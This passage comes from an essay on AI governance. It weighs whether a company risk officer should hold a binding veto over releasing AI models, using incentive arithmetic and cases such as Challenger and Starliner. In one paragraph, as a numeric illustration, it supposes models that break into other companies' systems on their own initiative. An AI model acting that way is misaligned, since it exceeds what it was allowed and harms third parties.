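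Ideally, a board that could override the officer would allow nine of the ten launches, for a benefit of $330 million in the first case. It will do that only if the directors count the harm to strangers. Directors who count only the company's share will override every block below 16.7%, and the veto will only cause a delay. OpenAI's rule that its committee must put the mission ahead of stockholders' interests is meant to address this problem.

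#### Pay, tenure and dismissal

Paying the officer more for launches would make the officer less cautious. A $0.5 million bonus would raise the highest chance of harm the officer would accept from 1% to exactly 5%. But nobody knows the real figures well enough to choose the right bonus, and a slightly larger one would make the officer too lax. Shares have the same effect. An officer whose shares would gain $0.9 million from a successful launch, on top of the $0.1 million bonus, would accept a 10% chance of harm.

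It is safer to leave out the bonus and reduce what the officer loses when a careful decision turns out badly, because this gives the officer no reason to want a launch. The company can pay the officer's legal costs, and the board can judge the decision on the evidence available at the time.

Short tenure has the opposite effect. If harm usually appears after the officer has moved on, and the officer suffers for it only one time in ten, the expected loss falls from $10 million to $1 million and the limit rises to 10%. A risk officer who plans to leave after two years has a reason to sign things that will go wrong in the third. Long appointments and long waits before selling shares both weaken that incentive.

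Protection from dismissal matters most. Suppose an unprotected officer who blocks a launch has a 20% chance of losing the job, and that losing it would also cost the officer $10 million. Blocking then has an expected cost of $2 million, so the officer would approve anything up to a 21% chance of harm, a riskier policy than the company's own. Even a 4% chance of dismissal would raise the limit from 1% to 5%. In theory, a small risk of dismissal would therefore correct the officer's excess caution, but no chief executive could be trusted to set that risk at the right level.

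There is some evidence that a risk officer's pay matters. Ellul and Yerramilli cite research which found that mortgage lenders had lower default rates on their loans when the risk manager took a larger share of the top executives' pay. That share probably reflects power within the company and has little to do with the size of any bonus, so a low-paid risk officer with no launch bonus would not meet the condition either.

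### Arguments against a binding veto

*Loss of ground to rivals.* Aebi and colleagues warn that a powerful risk officer may cost a bank profits in good years, and that investors may not appreciate it. In July 2007 Citigroup's chief executive, Charles Prince, explained the bank's lending by saying that as long as the music was playing, it had to get up and dance. He lost his job that November, after the bank announced billions of dollars in mortgage losses.

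The argument that "our competitors are doing it" is stronger in AI, because a rival's model might cause the same harm anyway, but how much stronger depends on the type of harm. Someone who wants help making a weapon needs only one willing model, so if a rival has already released one, holding back a second protects few people. But if each of two models has an independent 10% chance of breaking into other companies' systems on its own initiative, releasing the second raises the chance of at least one break-in from 10% to 19%, almost as large an increase as if the rival had released nothing. An officer who hears this argument should ask which case applies.

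The objection about competition is also more about whether to launch than about who decides. A board that can override the officer can take competition into account, so the objection counts mainly against a veto that no one can lift.

The risk of *over-caution* is harder to dismiss, because a protected officer will probably block some worthwhile launches, and those mistakes are hard to detect. In 2024 NASA decided not to bring two astronauts home in Boeing's Starliner capsule, whose thrusters had malfunctioned, although Boeing believed it was safe. The empty capsule landed without trouble. This doesn't show that NASA was wrong, but a risk officer with several such cases on record would have trouble persuading colleagues to accept the next refusal.

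A board override is the best remedy here too, and whether it works depends on the directors' incentives as well as the officer's. The restricted releases described earlier also make it easier to refuse.

Thiokol's engineers held their position, and NASA got approval to launch Challenger because Lund gave way. If one officer holds the veto, anyone who wants a dangerous model released, whether a chief executive, an investor or a foreign government, needs to persuade, exhaust or frighten only that person. Giving two officers a veto each makes a dangerous release less likely but also blocks more safe models. If each officer misses a dangerous model 20% of the time, and they judge independently, both miss it only 4% of the time. But if each wrongly blocks a safe model 10% of the time, at least one of them blocks it 19% of the time. In practice, two officers in the same company will share many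 blind spots, so the gain would be smaller.

With a veto in place, a company that wants to override it must pressure one more person than if the chief executive decided alone. The risk that this person gives in is a reason to add a second safeguard, such as a rule that anyone withdrawing a block must send the committee a written reason. That rule would have made Thiokol's reversal visible to the people at NASA who gave the final approval.

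*Diluted accountability* is the objection with the most evidence behind it. Warren Buffett told his shareholders that "a CEO must not delegate risk control", according to Governance Intelligence. If his company ever got into trouble, he wrote, the fault would be his and not that of a risk committee or chief risk officer. Kim Pernell, who led the research on derivatives with Dobbin, told the University of Toronto she thinks that appointing a chief risk officer signalled to other managers that somebody else was handling risk, so they had less reason to police themselves.

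In Aghion and Tirole's model, too, the more often a superior steps in, the less a subordinate gains from learning anything. Suppose the officer's tests settle 50% of launches instead of 20%, and the product team responds by putting in less effort, so that it knows the answer 50% of the time instead of 80%. The chance that anyone knows whether the AI model is safe then falls from 84% to 75%, so a company that strengthens its risk officer could end up knowing less about its models.

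This is a good argument against letting the officer's approval replace the product team's own judgement. It is weaker against a veto if the head of product must declare the model safe before the officer sees it and stays answerable for the launch, as a bank's business units do under the EBA's draft guidelines. The chief executive also stays responsible for every model that launches, so Buffett could keep his rule and still give somebody else the power to refuse a launch.
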